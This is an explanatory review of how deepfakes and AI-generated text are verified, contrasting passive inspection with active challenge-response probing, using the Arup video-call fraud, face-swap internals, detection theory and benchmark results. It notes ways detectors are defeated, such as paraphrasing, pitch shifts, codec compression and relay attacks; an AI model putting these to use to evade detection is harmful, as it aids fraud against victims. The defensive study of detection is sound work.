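# Active Probing and Passive Inspection for Verifying the Output of Generative AI

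## Two ways to check what a generator produces

Generative AI systems produce images, video, speech and text, and the people who receive this material have to decide whether to believe it. The verifier, meaning the person or program that makes this decision, can use passive inspection or active probing. In passive inspection, the verifier judges a finished output from the output alone, without influencing how it was made, as when a photo editor zooms in on the edge of a face. In active probing, the verifier presents the source with a fresh, unpredictable demand or disturbance and tests whether the response fits. The demand may be a challenge, such as an action to perform, a light pattern to reflect or a question to answer. For example, a bank clerk might ask a video caller to turn her head.

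Active probing and passive inspection are both possible in a live call. In January 2024, a finance clerk in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, inviting him to a video meeting about confidential transactions. Police told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) that the clerk was the only real person in the meeting; the others were deepfakes that looked and sounded like colleagues. Within a week he had made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. According to Prakash (2024), he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

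*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to show the danger of live face-swapping software, but the police describe a simpler method. According to their findings in *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Hong Kong Government to legislators in June 2024, the fraudsters generated the meeting in advance from public clips of the officer and never interacted with the clerk. After giving the order, they ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Looking at the video harmed the clerk because the familiar faces quieted his doubts. Asking an unexpected question would probably have stopped the fraud, since a recording cannot answer a question that its makers did not foresee.

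The victim had reasons not to probe the caller. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that the false officer spent most of the time giving instructions and left in a hurry, and quotes a police inspector as explaining that subordinates generally do not interrupt their supervisors. Inspection doesn't burden the caller and can be done in secret. But a probe shows some distrust, and fraudsters can choose a situation in which that is awkward.

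A question or two would not have exposed a live deepfake. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says he tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself after the incident. Using open-source software, he had one in about 45 minutes, though he did not find it very convincing. Such software follows the movements of the person using it, so a turned head in the image proves little by itself. The verifier also has to check whether the image distorts during the turn.

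### Traces and physics

Passive inspection examines a finished recording, and active probing examines the response to a challenge. Either method can use either of two kinds of evidence, which gives four combinations, though people often confuse the choice of method with the choice of evidence. A trace of synthesis is a statistical or visible mark left by the generating method, such as a blending edge around a face. A physics-based check tests whether the content obeys a physical relation, such as the geometry of shadows or the fall of a ball.

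| | Traces of synthesis | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive inspection** | Search a finished clip for a blending seam around the face | Test whether all the shadows in a photograph fit one light source |
| **Active probing** | Ask a caller to turn their head and watch the edge of the face for smearing or flicker | Flash a random light pattern from the caller's own screen and test whether the face reflects it |

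Both active examples come from the list of challenges for video calls in *Gotcha* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022). The table separates traces from physics because the two kinds of evidence stop working for different reasons. Traces are specific to a tool, so a detector that has learned the seams left by one face swapper may find nothing in the output of the next. Shadows follow the same geometry whatever the tool, so a physics-based check should keep working on new generators until they learn the physics. World models matter here because they are generators trained to predict how a scene evolves, sometimes in response to actions. A good enough world model would defeat the passive physics checks in the upper right cell of the table. One that also ran in real time and responded to changes in the scene would threaten the active checks in the lower right cell too. Both kinds of passive check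 have a further limit, which theorists have tried to make exact. The closer a generator's output comes to the distribution of genuine material, the less there is for a passive check to find.

Proactive marking fits neither row. It adds a signal or signed record at creation or capture, such as a watermark in a generated image or a camera's cryptographic signature on a photograph, so that someone can check the origin later. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of such provenance methods as answering "where did this come from?", whereas a forensic detector checks whether the material looks fake. The guideline described in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, a reply to legislators from July 2026, recommends that users of generative AI disclose it with watermarks, labels, metadata or digital signatures. But marking relies on the cooperation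 of whoever makes the content, and the people who defrauded Arup had no reason to label their video. A missing mark would count against a video only if nearly all genuine video carried one.

### What the verifier wants to know

A verifier who asks "Is it fake?" may want to test any of at least four claims, and a test of one may not test the others. The claims are that a recording is not synthetic, that a live person is present, that the person is the one named, and that a statement is true.

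Whether media is synthetic, whether a live person is present, and who that person is are separate questions. A genuine recording of the chief financial officer, replayed into a meeting, contains nothing synthetic, but the officer is not present. An impostor wearing a synthetic face is a live person whose picture is false. Mittal and colleagues compare their method to a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to tell people from bots, and stress that it needs no prior knowledge of the user, unlike a password or a biometric match. This makes the method easy to use on strangers, but it also means the method cannot establish who they are.

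ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that prosecutors in New York charged three people in November 2026 over thefts of about $129 million. According to the indictment, the group used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice, and sometimes his image, on phone and video calls with an employee. They then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, played by one of the defendants with the help of a handwritten script. If that defendant spoke in his own voice, as the description suggests, his call contained no synthetic media for a test to detect.

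The anti-fraud tips that IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education council, passes on from the police include both kinds of test without distinguishing them. Asking a caller to make specific gestures tests whether the picture is synthetic. Asking for a code word agreed in advance tests the caller's identity, and works just as well over a bad phone line. Both are vulnerable to a relay attack, in which the attacker passes the challenge to a real person elsewhere and sends back that person's response. For instance, an attacker might coax the code word out of the real colleague on a second call.

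Even a real colleague, live and correctly identified, may be wrong, so the statement itself also needs checking. Arup avoided further losses because the clerk contacted head office, where people knew that nobody had ordered the transfers. With a chatbot's answers, the truth of the statement is the only one of the four claims still in doubt. Everyone knows that a machine wrote the text, so searching it for traces of synthesis is pointless. The verifier has to check the content or ask the model further questions and see whether its answers hold up.

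### Inside a live face swap

Real-time face-swap software replaces the on-screen face of the person at the webcam (the impostor) with another person's (the target) during a call. The target's face follows the impostor's movements. Mittal and colleagues describe the parts that the common tools share.

1. A neural network finds the impostor's face in the webcam frame and draws a box around it.
2. Another network marks the landmarks, which are key points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
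3. The software uses the landmarks to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. This is alignment, and the swapping network works poorly without it.
4. A segmentation step works out which pixels belong to the visible face and where something covers it, such as a hand.
5. The swapper, typically an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it), predicts how the target's face would look with the same pose, expression and lighting.
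6. The software reverses the alignment and lays the new inner face over the impostor's own head. It blurs the border and adjusts the skin colour to match the forehead and neck.
7. A virtual camera, a program that presents itself to the computer as a webcam, passes the finished frame to the calling application.

Most challenges aim at one of these steps. A sharp turn of the head gives the swapper a pose unlike the mostly frontal faces in its training data, a hand across the cheek makes segmentation harder, and a torch held to one side requires the swapper to predict lighting that may be missing from its training data for the target. Mittal and colleagues argue that each part works well only within its own range of conditions, so the result is convincing only while the input stays within all of those ranges.

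They also assume that the impostor may be an adaptive attacker, one who knows the kinds of challenge in advance and adjusts to them. The particular demand therefore has to be unpredictable, for example a turn of 45 degrees to the left and 30 degrees down, held for a set time. Even then, the attacker can fix the weakness that a challenge targets. *FaceFusion*, one of the tools that Firc and colleagues tested, has an optional mask that leaves a hand in front of the face untouched, which addresses the weakness that a hand-over-face challenge is meant to expose.

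All seven steps have to keep pace with the call. Mittal and colleagues treat 15 frames a second as enough to seem live. In their measurements, *DeepFaceLab*, a popular tool, ran at 1.2 frames a second on an ordinary eight-core processor and 23.5 with a mid-range graphics card. In 2022 they set aside diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in repeated steps, because none combined high quality with real-time speed. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a face swapper from this broad family that runs at 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes. Much of the saving in computation comes from generating only the region around the face, since the impostor's own video already supplies the pose, the light and the background.

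A generator that produces many frames per second can still lag because of rendering delay, the extra time it needs before its response can appear. The method of Luo and colleagues generates video in short chunks, and each frame depends on later frames in its chunk as well as earlier ones. The first frame of a chunk therefore cannot be generated until the impostor has performed the last. A verifier who times the response to a surprise demand may be able to measure that wait even when the picture has no visible flaw.

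### Where the fake enters

The virtual camera in the last step makes the live face swap an injection attack, in which the attacker feeds a synthetic stream into an application as though it came from the camera. In a presentation attack, the camera is real and the attacker shows it a false object, such as a photo, a mask or a robot face. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models (2026)*, a survey of forged identity documents, makes the same distinction for passports and identity cards and notes that injection may bypass any check that relies on the physical material or on the sensor. For example, a program that looks for the flatness of a printed photo has no flatness to detect if no photo was in front of a lens. Firc and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing how well biometric systems resist presentation attacks, does not cover injection through a virtual camera.

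A verifier can also actively probe the camera, without the user doing anything or anyone examining the face. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) had a web page request odd picture settings from the user's camera, such as a height of 11 or 3,001 pixels, and record how the camera responded and how quickly. The timing can differ because real cameras have hardware to reconfigure and virtual ones mostly do not. In one pair of sessions on the same operating system and browser, the real camera took more than fifty times as long as the virtual one on four of six requests.

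### Counting errors

Three measures recur in the experiments on all these methods. The missed-attack rate, called APCER in the biometrics standard, is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The false-alarm rate, or BPCER, is the share of genuine items that the system rejects as attacks. Both rates depend on where the verifier sets the threshold. The third measure, AUC, is independent of the threshold and is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

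Suppose a detector gives four fakes the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five genuine clips the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of a fake and a genuine clip, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, the system misses one fake in four (25%) and raises a false alarm on one genuine clip in five (20%). Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the system still misses the fake. Lowering it to 0.35 catches that fake, but the false alarm remains. The AUC is 0.95 at every threshold, so a bank cannot tell from a high AUC how many customers it will turn away.

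When attacks are rare, false alarms become the larger problem. The complete system of Firc and colleagues missed 2 of 72 attack sessions (2.8%) and raised false alarms in 4 of 36 genuine ones (11.1%). These rates come from a small test with six volunteers, but if they held for 100,000 calls, 100 of them attacks, the system would stop about 97 attacks and reject about 11,100 honest callers. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Attacks may make up an even smaller share of ordinary calls. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) records 11,565 technology crimes in the city from January to May 2026, none of them a scam involving a deepfake.

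On a live call, the verifier can give a rejected caller another challenge. If errors on the two challenges were independent, rejecting only callers who fail both would cut a false-alarm rate of 11% to a little over 1%, though it would also miss more attacks. The errors will often not be independent, since a caller who fails because of a dark room or a poor webcam will probably fail again.

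## What theory and simulation say about asking versus looking

Passive inspection has a limit that no improvement in the detector can remove. The verifier receives one item, drawn at random either from the genuine recordings that people might send or from everything that a particular generator might produce, and has to guess which source it came from. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) sets up the problem this way for student essays, but the argument applies equally well to images, voices and video.

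The total variation distance (TV) between the two lotteries is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. An event here is any feature or combination of features that a verifier might look for. If 30% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine clips have a flickering hairline, and nothing else separates the two groups better, TV is 0.25. TV ranges from 0, when the lotteries are identical, to 1, when no item could have come from both.

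At any threshold, a detector flags some set of items, and landing in that set is itself an event. The share of fakes that it flags can therefore exceed the share of genuine items that it flags by at most TV. At a false-alarm rate of x, it catches at most x + TV of the fakes, and never more than all of them. AUC is the average catch rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1, so averaging this ceiling gives a ceiling on AUC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, work out the integral:

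AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine authors would catch at most 11% of the fakes. A university might reasonably want to catch more than 90% at that false-alarm rate, which would require a TV above 0.89.

This ceiling assumes a verifier who knows the distributions of human and machine text perfectly, which nobody does. Schnell doubts that human writing has a single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a scientist working in a second language. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native writers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT had enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. Schnell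 also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for the essays of one standardised exam, reported near-perfect separation and found no bias against non-native writers. A detector may therefore work well on the population it was built for but badly on others.

### Whether the gap is closing

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models come closer to human text, and they offer two pieces of evidence. First, they trained small neural networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could compute TV exactly, and TV fell as the networks grew. Real text has too many possible passages for an exact computation, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared the order of the groups in web text with their order in the output of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. TV again fell as the models grew. The GPT-2 result is weak evidence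 because merging words into groups can only hide differences, and a model that chose the wrong words from the right groups would have a TV of zero.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Training a language model to predict human text reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse the model predicts the text than a perfect predictor would. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half that divergence. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes from this that detection works only until the model is close enough to human text. But companies then train their chatbots further to be helpful and polite, which may make their prose less like ordinary human writing again.

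An attacker can make detection harder by paraphrasing a model's output, without waiting for better models. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran GPT-2's text through a paraphrasing program, the AUC of the detector DetectGPT fell from 0.965 to 0.598. Watermarks are meant to raise TV, but paraphrasing weakens them too. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the watermark detector found 99.8% of watermarked passages before paraphrasing and less than 20% after five rounds. Human raters judged that 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

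### The reply: collect more samples

The verifier often has more than one item to examine. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a Twitter account, which may have a long history of posts. If the posts are drawn independently from the same distribution, the verifier can compare collections of posts. The TV between collections approaches 1 as they grow, as long as the TV for a single post is above zero. According to their formula, the number of posts needed to reach a given AUC grows as 1/TV², so halving the single-post TV quadruples the number.

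Suppose one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%, so TV for a single toss is 0.1. A verifier who sees one toss and guesses which coin it was will be right 55% of the time, and needs about 270 tosses to be right 95% of the time. The number needed also depends on how the difference is distributed. Suppose instead that one fake in ten contains something no genuine item ever contains, one genuine item in ten contains something no fake does, and the rest are indistinguishable. TV is again 0.1, but 22 items are now enough, because the verifier only has to find one that contains either feature. Chakraborty and colleagues present 1/TV² as the sample size the best possible detector requires, but it better describes cases where the difference is spread thinly over all items.

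In one experiment, a simple classifier distinguished news and encyclopedia passages from GPT-2's continuations of them with an AUC of 0.73 when given one passage and 0.97 when given two from the same source. GPT-2's text is easy to detect by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that a second passage helps than of how much it helps.

Collecting more samples helps less with video calls than with Twitter accounts. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the verifier needs more samples when the samples depend on one another, as the frames of a call do heavily. Ten minutes at 15 frames a second gives 9,000 frames, but they all show one face in one room, and one program generated them. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) raises a similar problem for classrooms, where a detector has to work from one submission, while the reply assumes several independent samples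 from known distributions.

Extra samples don't help if TV is exactly zero, and heavy enough editing can make it zero. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives the condition. Suppose some human source gives every possible next word at least 80% of the probability that the machine gives it. An editor who replaces each word with 20% probability, and chooses the replacements well, can then reproduce the human source exactly. If the minimum is 95% instead of 80%, replacing each word with 5% probability is enough. With less editing than the condition requires, a suitable test can still separate the two sources.

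### Testing the response against the demand

A verifier who issues a challenge, rather than only inspecting what arrives, can test whether the response fits that challenge. Schnell describes this as designing the experiment. Each way of questioning produces two probability distributions over whole exchanges, one for a genuine respondent and one for a fake, and the verifier looks for the questions that make the two differ most. The ceiling on AUC still applies to the exchange as a whole, but the verifier now has some control over the total variation distance (TV) that sets it.

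A replayed recording is the clearest case. Suppose a bank asks callers to make one of eight gestures, chosen uniformly at random, and a fraudster has a real clip of the customer making one of them. If stolen clips also show the eight gestures equally often, they have the same distribution as genuine responses, so TV is 0 and no detector that looks only at the clip can have an AUC above 0.5. But an honest customer makes the requested gesture, while the clip, recorded before the bank chose, matches the request only one time in eight. TV for the request and gesture together is therefore 7/8. If the bank makes a fresh choice in each of three rounds, the recording passes all three with probability (1/8)³ = 1/512, or about 0.2%.

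The calculation assumes that the fraudster can't switch clips. Someone who had all eight clips and could switch between them quickly would pass every one of the 512 possible sequences. The range of demands therefore has to be too large to record in advance, as with arbitrary head angles or a random path across a screen. The bank also has to limit attempts, since a fraudster who makes 512 calls should expect one success.

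Honest customers sometimes fail as well. If they pass each round 95% of the time, a bank that requires three passes out of three turns away 14% of them. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), which gave Captcha puzzles a theoretical basis, shows that a verifier can widen any gap between the pass rates of people and programs as far as desired by repeating the test and choosing how many failures to allow. With four rounds and one failure allowed, the bank would turn away 1.4% of honest customers and accept the recording 0.7% of the time. Firc and colleagues also draw their actions at random and set a time limit on each one.

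### What a live impostor can match

A real-time face swap removes most of this advantage, because the impostor can perform whatever the verifier asks, and the response fits the challenge as well as a genuine one would. The verifier can still look for rendering delay and for rendering errors, which a difficult pose may make larger. In a relay attack, a real person performs the action, so there are no rendering errors to find.

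Kably (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, proposed and simulated a test that uses the timing of eye responses to check for a live person. A dot moves along a random path on a screen while its brightness changes at random, and an infrared camera records where the eyes point and how wide the pupils are. A person's gaze trails the dot by about 150 milliseconds, and the pupil starts to shrink about 290 milliseconds after the light brightens. The score rises when the gaze follows the path and the pupil follows the brightness, and falls when the two lags differ from these typical values.

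No human subjects took part. For each condition, Kably drew 10,000 simulated responses, with lags that varied around the typical values. A simulated deepfake had the same lags as a genuine person plus a fixed rendering delay, and a simulated replay had lags spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds. The replay was easy to catch, with an AUC of 0.996. For deepfakes, the AUC depended on the delay and on how many rounds the verifier averaged:

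| Rendering delay | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 ms | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 25 ms | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 50 ms | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging over ten rounds reduces the effect of natural variation in a person's lags and makes the delay easier to detect, which is why the 25-millisecond case improves so much. At zero delay, ten rounds are as useless as one. This result follows from Kably's definition of a deepfake as a genuine response plus a delay. The simulation adds an estimate of how large the delay has to be to be detectable, given the assumed variation in human lags.

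The gain from extra rounds also depends on the rounds being independent. Kably notes that a real rendering system may be consistently fast or slow, which would reduce the gain. People can be consistently fast or slow too. If a customer's pupils always respond 30 milliseconds later than average, all ten rounds will show late responses, and the verifier will wrongly judge her a deepfake with more confidence than after one round. If all the variation were between people and none between rounds, the verifier would learn no more from ten rounds than from one.

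The simulation also leaves out the network. In a video call at 15 frames a second, frames are 67 milliseconds apart, and the connection adds a varying delay, so an honest caller on a poor connection may look slower than a fraudster on a good one. How much delay real attacks add has to be measured on live calls.

The test could be beaten in a way that Kably does not model. Adding the rendering delay to a person's natural lag makes sense for a face swap, where someone has to react before the software can draw anything. A generator that read the dot's path directly from the screen would not have to wait for a human reaction. If it could draw an eye within the 150 milliseconds that a real eye takes to follow the dot, it could match a real eye's timing.

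### Choosing the next challenge

A verifier on a live call can choose each challenge after seeing the response to the last. The statistician Herman Chernoff gave a rule for such choices in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted 1992). At each step, the experimenter takes the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and picks the experiment that would build up evidence fastest against the rival that is hardest to rule out. Suppose a bank clerk thinks a caller is probably genuine but has not ruled out a recording or a face swap. A correct response to a request for a random gesture is strong evidence against a recording but almost none against a face swap. After two or three correct gestures, the clerk should switch to asking the caller to pass a hand across their face, to test for a face swap.

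According to Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, Chernoff proved his procedure asymptotically optimal when the number of hypotheses is finite. Roughly, this means that no other procedure does noticeably better when experiments take so little time and effort that the experimenter can run a great many. Few callers will accept that many challenges, so a shortcut described by Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, suits a brief call better. After each result, the experimenter chooses the next test as if it were the last. Chernoff writes that this seems to give satisfactory results in many cases, though people seldom compare it with the best procedure.

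Chernoff also distinguishes experiments that give a fresh, independent result each time, as in most of the theory, from cases like a doctor repeating a test on the same patient, which mostly shows whether the first reading was a mistake. Asking the same caller to turn their head five times is closer to the doctor's case. Chernoff's experimenter also studies a fixed state of nature, whereas a fraudster who fails one kind of challenge can come back with different software.

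Someone inspecting a finished recording can also proceed step by step. Chernoff gives the example of an analyst who sorts heart tracings into healthy and diseased by examining one feature after another. But the tracing was complete before the analyst started, so choosing features well only helps to extract information it already contains.

### Relying on what machines find hard

Every challenge depends on a task that a genuine person can do and a generator can't. Von Ahn and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that programs will always fail a CAPTCHA, since they regard the human brain as a program that passes. So they borrow a method from cryptographers, who assume that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time and design codes that are safe if the assumption is true. Von Ahn and colleagues assume that some AI problem, such as reading distorted words, is hard, and design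 tests so that any program with a high pass rate could be used to solve that problem.

They also assume the attacker knows everything about the test except the random choices the verifier makes each time. This rules out a secret list of trick questions, because a leak would break the test without any advance in AI. Mittal and colleagues make the same assumption about impostors on video calls.

Von Ahn and colleagues call a problem hard if the people who work on it agree that it is, and they acknowledge that many of those people expect every such problem to be solved eventually. Cryptographers who worry about faster factoring can switch to longer numbers, but a task for AI can't be made harder in the same way. The verifier can repeat the test, so that a program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time, but this works only while people do better than programs. Once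 a program passes as often as people do, repetition helps as little as it did in Kably's simulation at zero delay.

The early puzzles soon became unreliable. *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions reports that programs had solved the distorted-text puzzles on Microsoft's Hotmail as much as 60% of the time. The challenges for video calls also depend on the limits of current software, for instance that face-swapping software handles a hand in front of the face badly or cannot draw a frame within 50 milliseconds. Developers are working to remove these limits. Some claims about computations can be checked with a mathematical guarantee that does not expire, but nobody has such a check for whether the face on a screen belongs to a living person.

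An assumption that holds only for a short time is less of a problem for a live challenge than for a recording. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that when a test has to be answered within a short time, a program written later can't affect it. A caller who answered a challenge in 2026 could only have used generators available then, while an undated video that surfaces in 2030 may have come from any generator that existed by that year.

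## Experiments on detectors that look for traces of synthesis

The ceiling on AUC applies to the best possible detector, and the detectors in use can fall far below it. Most are neural networks. A developer trains the network on labelled genuine and fake items until it scores the fakes higher than the genuine items. The verifier then flags a new clip if its score is above a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes another labelled collection, and the threshold suits new material only if that material resembles the collection.

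A detector's threshold is often set where its missed-attack rate equals its false-alarm rate. This shared value is the equal error rate, which is 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare speech detectors.

### What the detectors look for

A network can find traces without guidance, but researchers often train it to detect a particular kind. Face X-ray, one of the detectors reviewed in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025), looks for blending edges. Let M be the share of a pixel that comes from the pasted face, from 0 in the background to 1 in the middle of the face. Face X-ray estimates B = 4M(1 − M) for every pixel. B is 0 where the pixel comes from a single image and 1 where both images contribute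 equally, so a map of B shows a bright ring around a swapped face and stays dark for a genuine photo. The developers make training examples by blending pairs of real photos, so the network doesn't depend on the output of any particular face swapper. It performs worse on heavily compressed images and on fully generated ones, which have no blending edge.

Other detectors examine an image's frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, as across a sky, and high frequencies are fine detail such as hair or sensor noise. Generative networks enlarge small internal grids of numbers into full images, and von Stryk and Keuper (2026) explain in *LAION-Mobile* that this step fails to reproduce the spread of frequencies in natural images. A pattern specific to one generator can serve as its fingerprint. Gazis and colleagues say that GANs, an older family of generators in which one network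 makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, may leave such fingerprints.

Generated video can also flicker when the generator does not keep the face, light and lip movements consistent from frame to frame. D3, a detector that needs no training on fakes, measures how the rate of change between frames varies over time.

### Unfamiliar fakes

Traces can disappear when synthesis tools change. *Celeb-DF* (2019) introduced face-swap videos with higher resolution and better-matched colours, reducing flaws that many detectors relied on. The average AUC across detectors was around 0.80 on the first generation of test sets, where some detectors were nearly perfect, but below 0.70 on Celeb-DF and two other newer sets. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) describes a later public contest in which 40% of the entries scored worse on the final test videos than a program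 that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated online. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or the checking site TrueMedia.org. A team of seven labelled the items by tracing originals and looking for signs of manipulation. The researchers ran three open-source detectors for each medium, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The first three columns of this table give AUCs averaged over the three detectors, and the last gives the AUC of the best commercial product.

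| | Original test data | Material from 2024 | After retraining | Best commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

People tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than an ordinary feed. The audio results may overstate the accuracy of commercial products, because when sources could not establish whether a clip was fake, the team labeled it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Even so, no commercial product reached 90% accuracy in any medium. Retraining greatly improved audio detection, but the training and test items both came from 2024, so the gain is little evidence of how well retrained detectors would work on generators released later.

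### Current video generators

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) matched 271 genuine clips of people speaking in public with 2,420 clips from seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They wrote a text prompt from each genuine clip and gave it to the generators so that the two groups would differ little in content. Nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on a recent face-swap and talking-face benchmark. On the new clips, their AUCs fell to between 0.44 and 0.70.

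The newest benchmark, *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), is harder still. It tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake. The fakes came from recent models such as Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, and some were only partly synthetic, with a replaced person or altered lighting. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes, and 16 of the 18 caught 4% or less. D3 had the highest AUC, 0.69, but caught only 1.3% of the fakes at that setting, about as many as guessing would.

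### How compression and cameras shift scores

Video platforms re-encode uploads to save space, which discards much of the fine detail that frequency-based detectors rely on. Liu and colleagues isolated this effect by scoring the same videos before and after simulated uploads to platforms such as WhatsApp and TikTok. The AUC of WaveRep, which relies on fine detail, fell from 0.93 before any upload to about 0.5 after five, while D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout. Unfamiliar generators and content also reduce performance, since Skyra-RL, a detector built on a vision-language model, scored 0.74 on an older benchmark but 0.63 on the new videos before any compression.

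The tests went straight from no uploads to five, so they don't show how much survives one or two. WaveRep's overall AUC of 0.64 suggests that a good deal does, since about four in ten videos in the full benchmark went through only one simulated upload. But in a separate simulation of social sharing, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of fakes recognised by five versions of specially trained detectors fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

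Cameras can also make genuine footage look synthetic. Liu and colleagues found that D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine clips with hunting autofocus, colour fringes, grain or skewed fast-moving objects than on ordinary genuine clips.

Detectors may also mistake genuine phone photographs for synthetic images, because phones merge several exposures and remove noise with neural networks, some of them related to image generators. Von Stryk and Keuper gathered 935,399 smartphone photos from a public web collection and ran twelve detectors on a sample of 9,115 (one slow detector scored only 738). They set each threshold at the equal error rate, first on images from an older GAN and then on a 2026 mix of genuine and AI-generated images. One detector, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of the phone photos at the older threshold and 39.1% at the newer one. The older threshold gave few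 false alarms because it was so high that UnivFD would also have missed almost all of the modern fakes.

The 39.1% is weak evidence of a problem specific to phones, because UnivFD's AUC on the 2026 mix was only 0.60. A detector that weak typically flags about four in ten genuine images at its equal error rate, whatever camera took them. Two other detectors flagged around 90% of the phone photos, far more than guessing would explain, so something about these photos does seem to affect those detectors.

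The phones' image processing may not be what causes the false alarms. Only two detectors raised significantly more false alarms on phones with heavier processing, and four raised fewer. The collection also contains almost no photos from phones released since 2021, whose software alters images most.

### Synthetic speech

Wu and colleagues compared two passive speech detectors with two watermarking systems, using the same recordings and the equal error rate throughout. The passive detectors' developers had already trained them on a standard 2019 set. Wu and colleagues trained the watermarking systems on the same set, tested all four on fakes that came mostly from unfamiliar generators, and then applied 17 kinds of transmission or manipulation. These are the equal error rates on the 2019 test set:

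| | Unaltered | Average of 17 alterations | Opus codec | Pitch shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (passive) | 0.8% | 23.8% | 36.3% | 66.1% |
| SSL-AASIST (passive) | 0.2% | 12.4% | 27.6% | 48.4% |
| Timbre (watermark) | 0.0% | 8.9% | 17.4% | 52.6% |
| AudioSeal (watermark) | 0.0% | 24.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

Fraudsters could weaken all four systems without any special technique, because internet calls and streaming services already use the Opus codec. Shifting the pitch by up to five semitones reduced the systems to chance performance or worse. SSL-AASIST, the stronger passive detector, coped with background noise much better than AASIST, possibly because it builds on a network that had already learned general features of speech from a large body of recordings.

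The comparison favours the watermarks in one respect, because Wu and colleagues embedded one message in every genuine recording and another in every fake. A phone call from a stranger will probably carry no watermark, so only the passive detector could be used on it.

### People as detectors

People who judge a clip by looking or listening are also inspecting it passively. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes chance. Averages ranged from 52.0% for text to 62.1% for audio. A newer meta-analysis of still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers 36 studies and 13,197 participants. It found an accuracy of 56.1%, which is above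 chance, and 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection.

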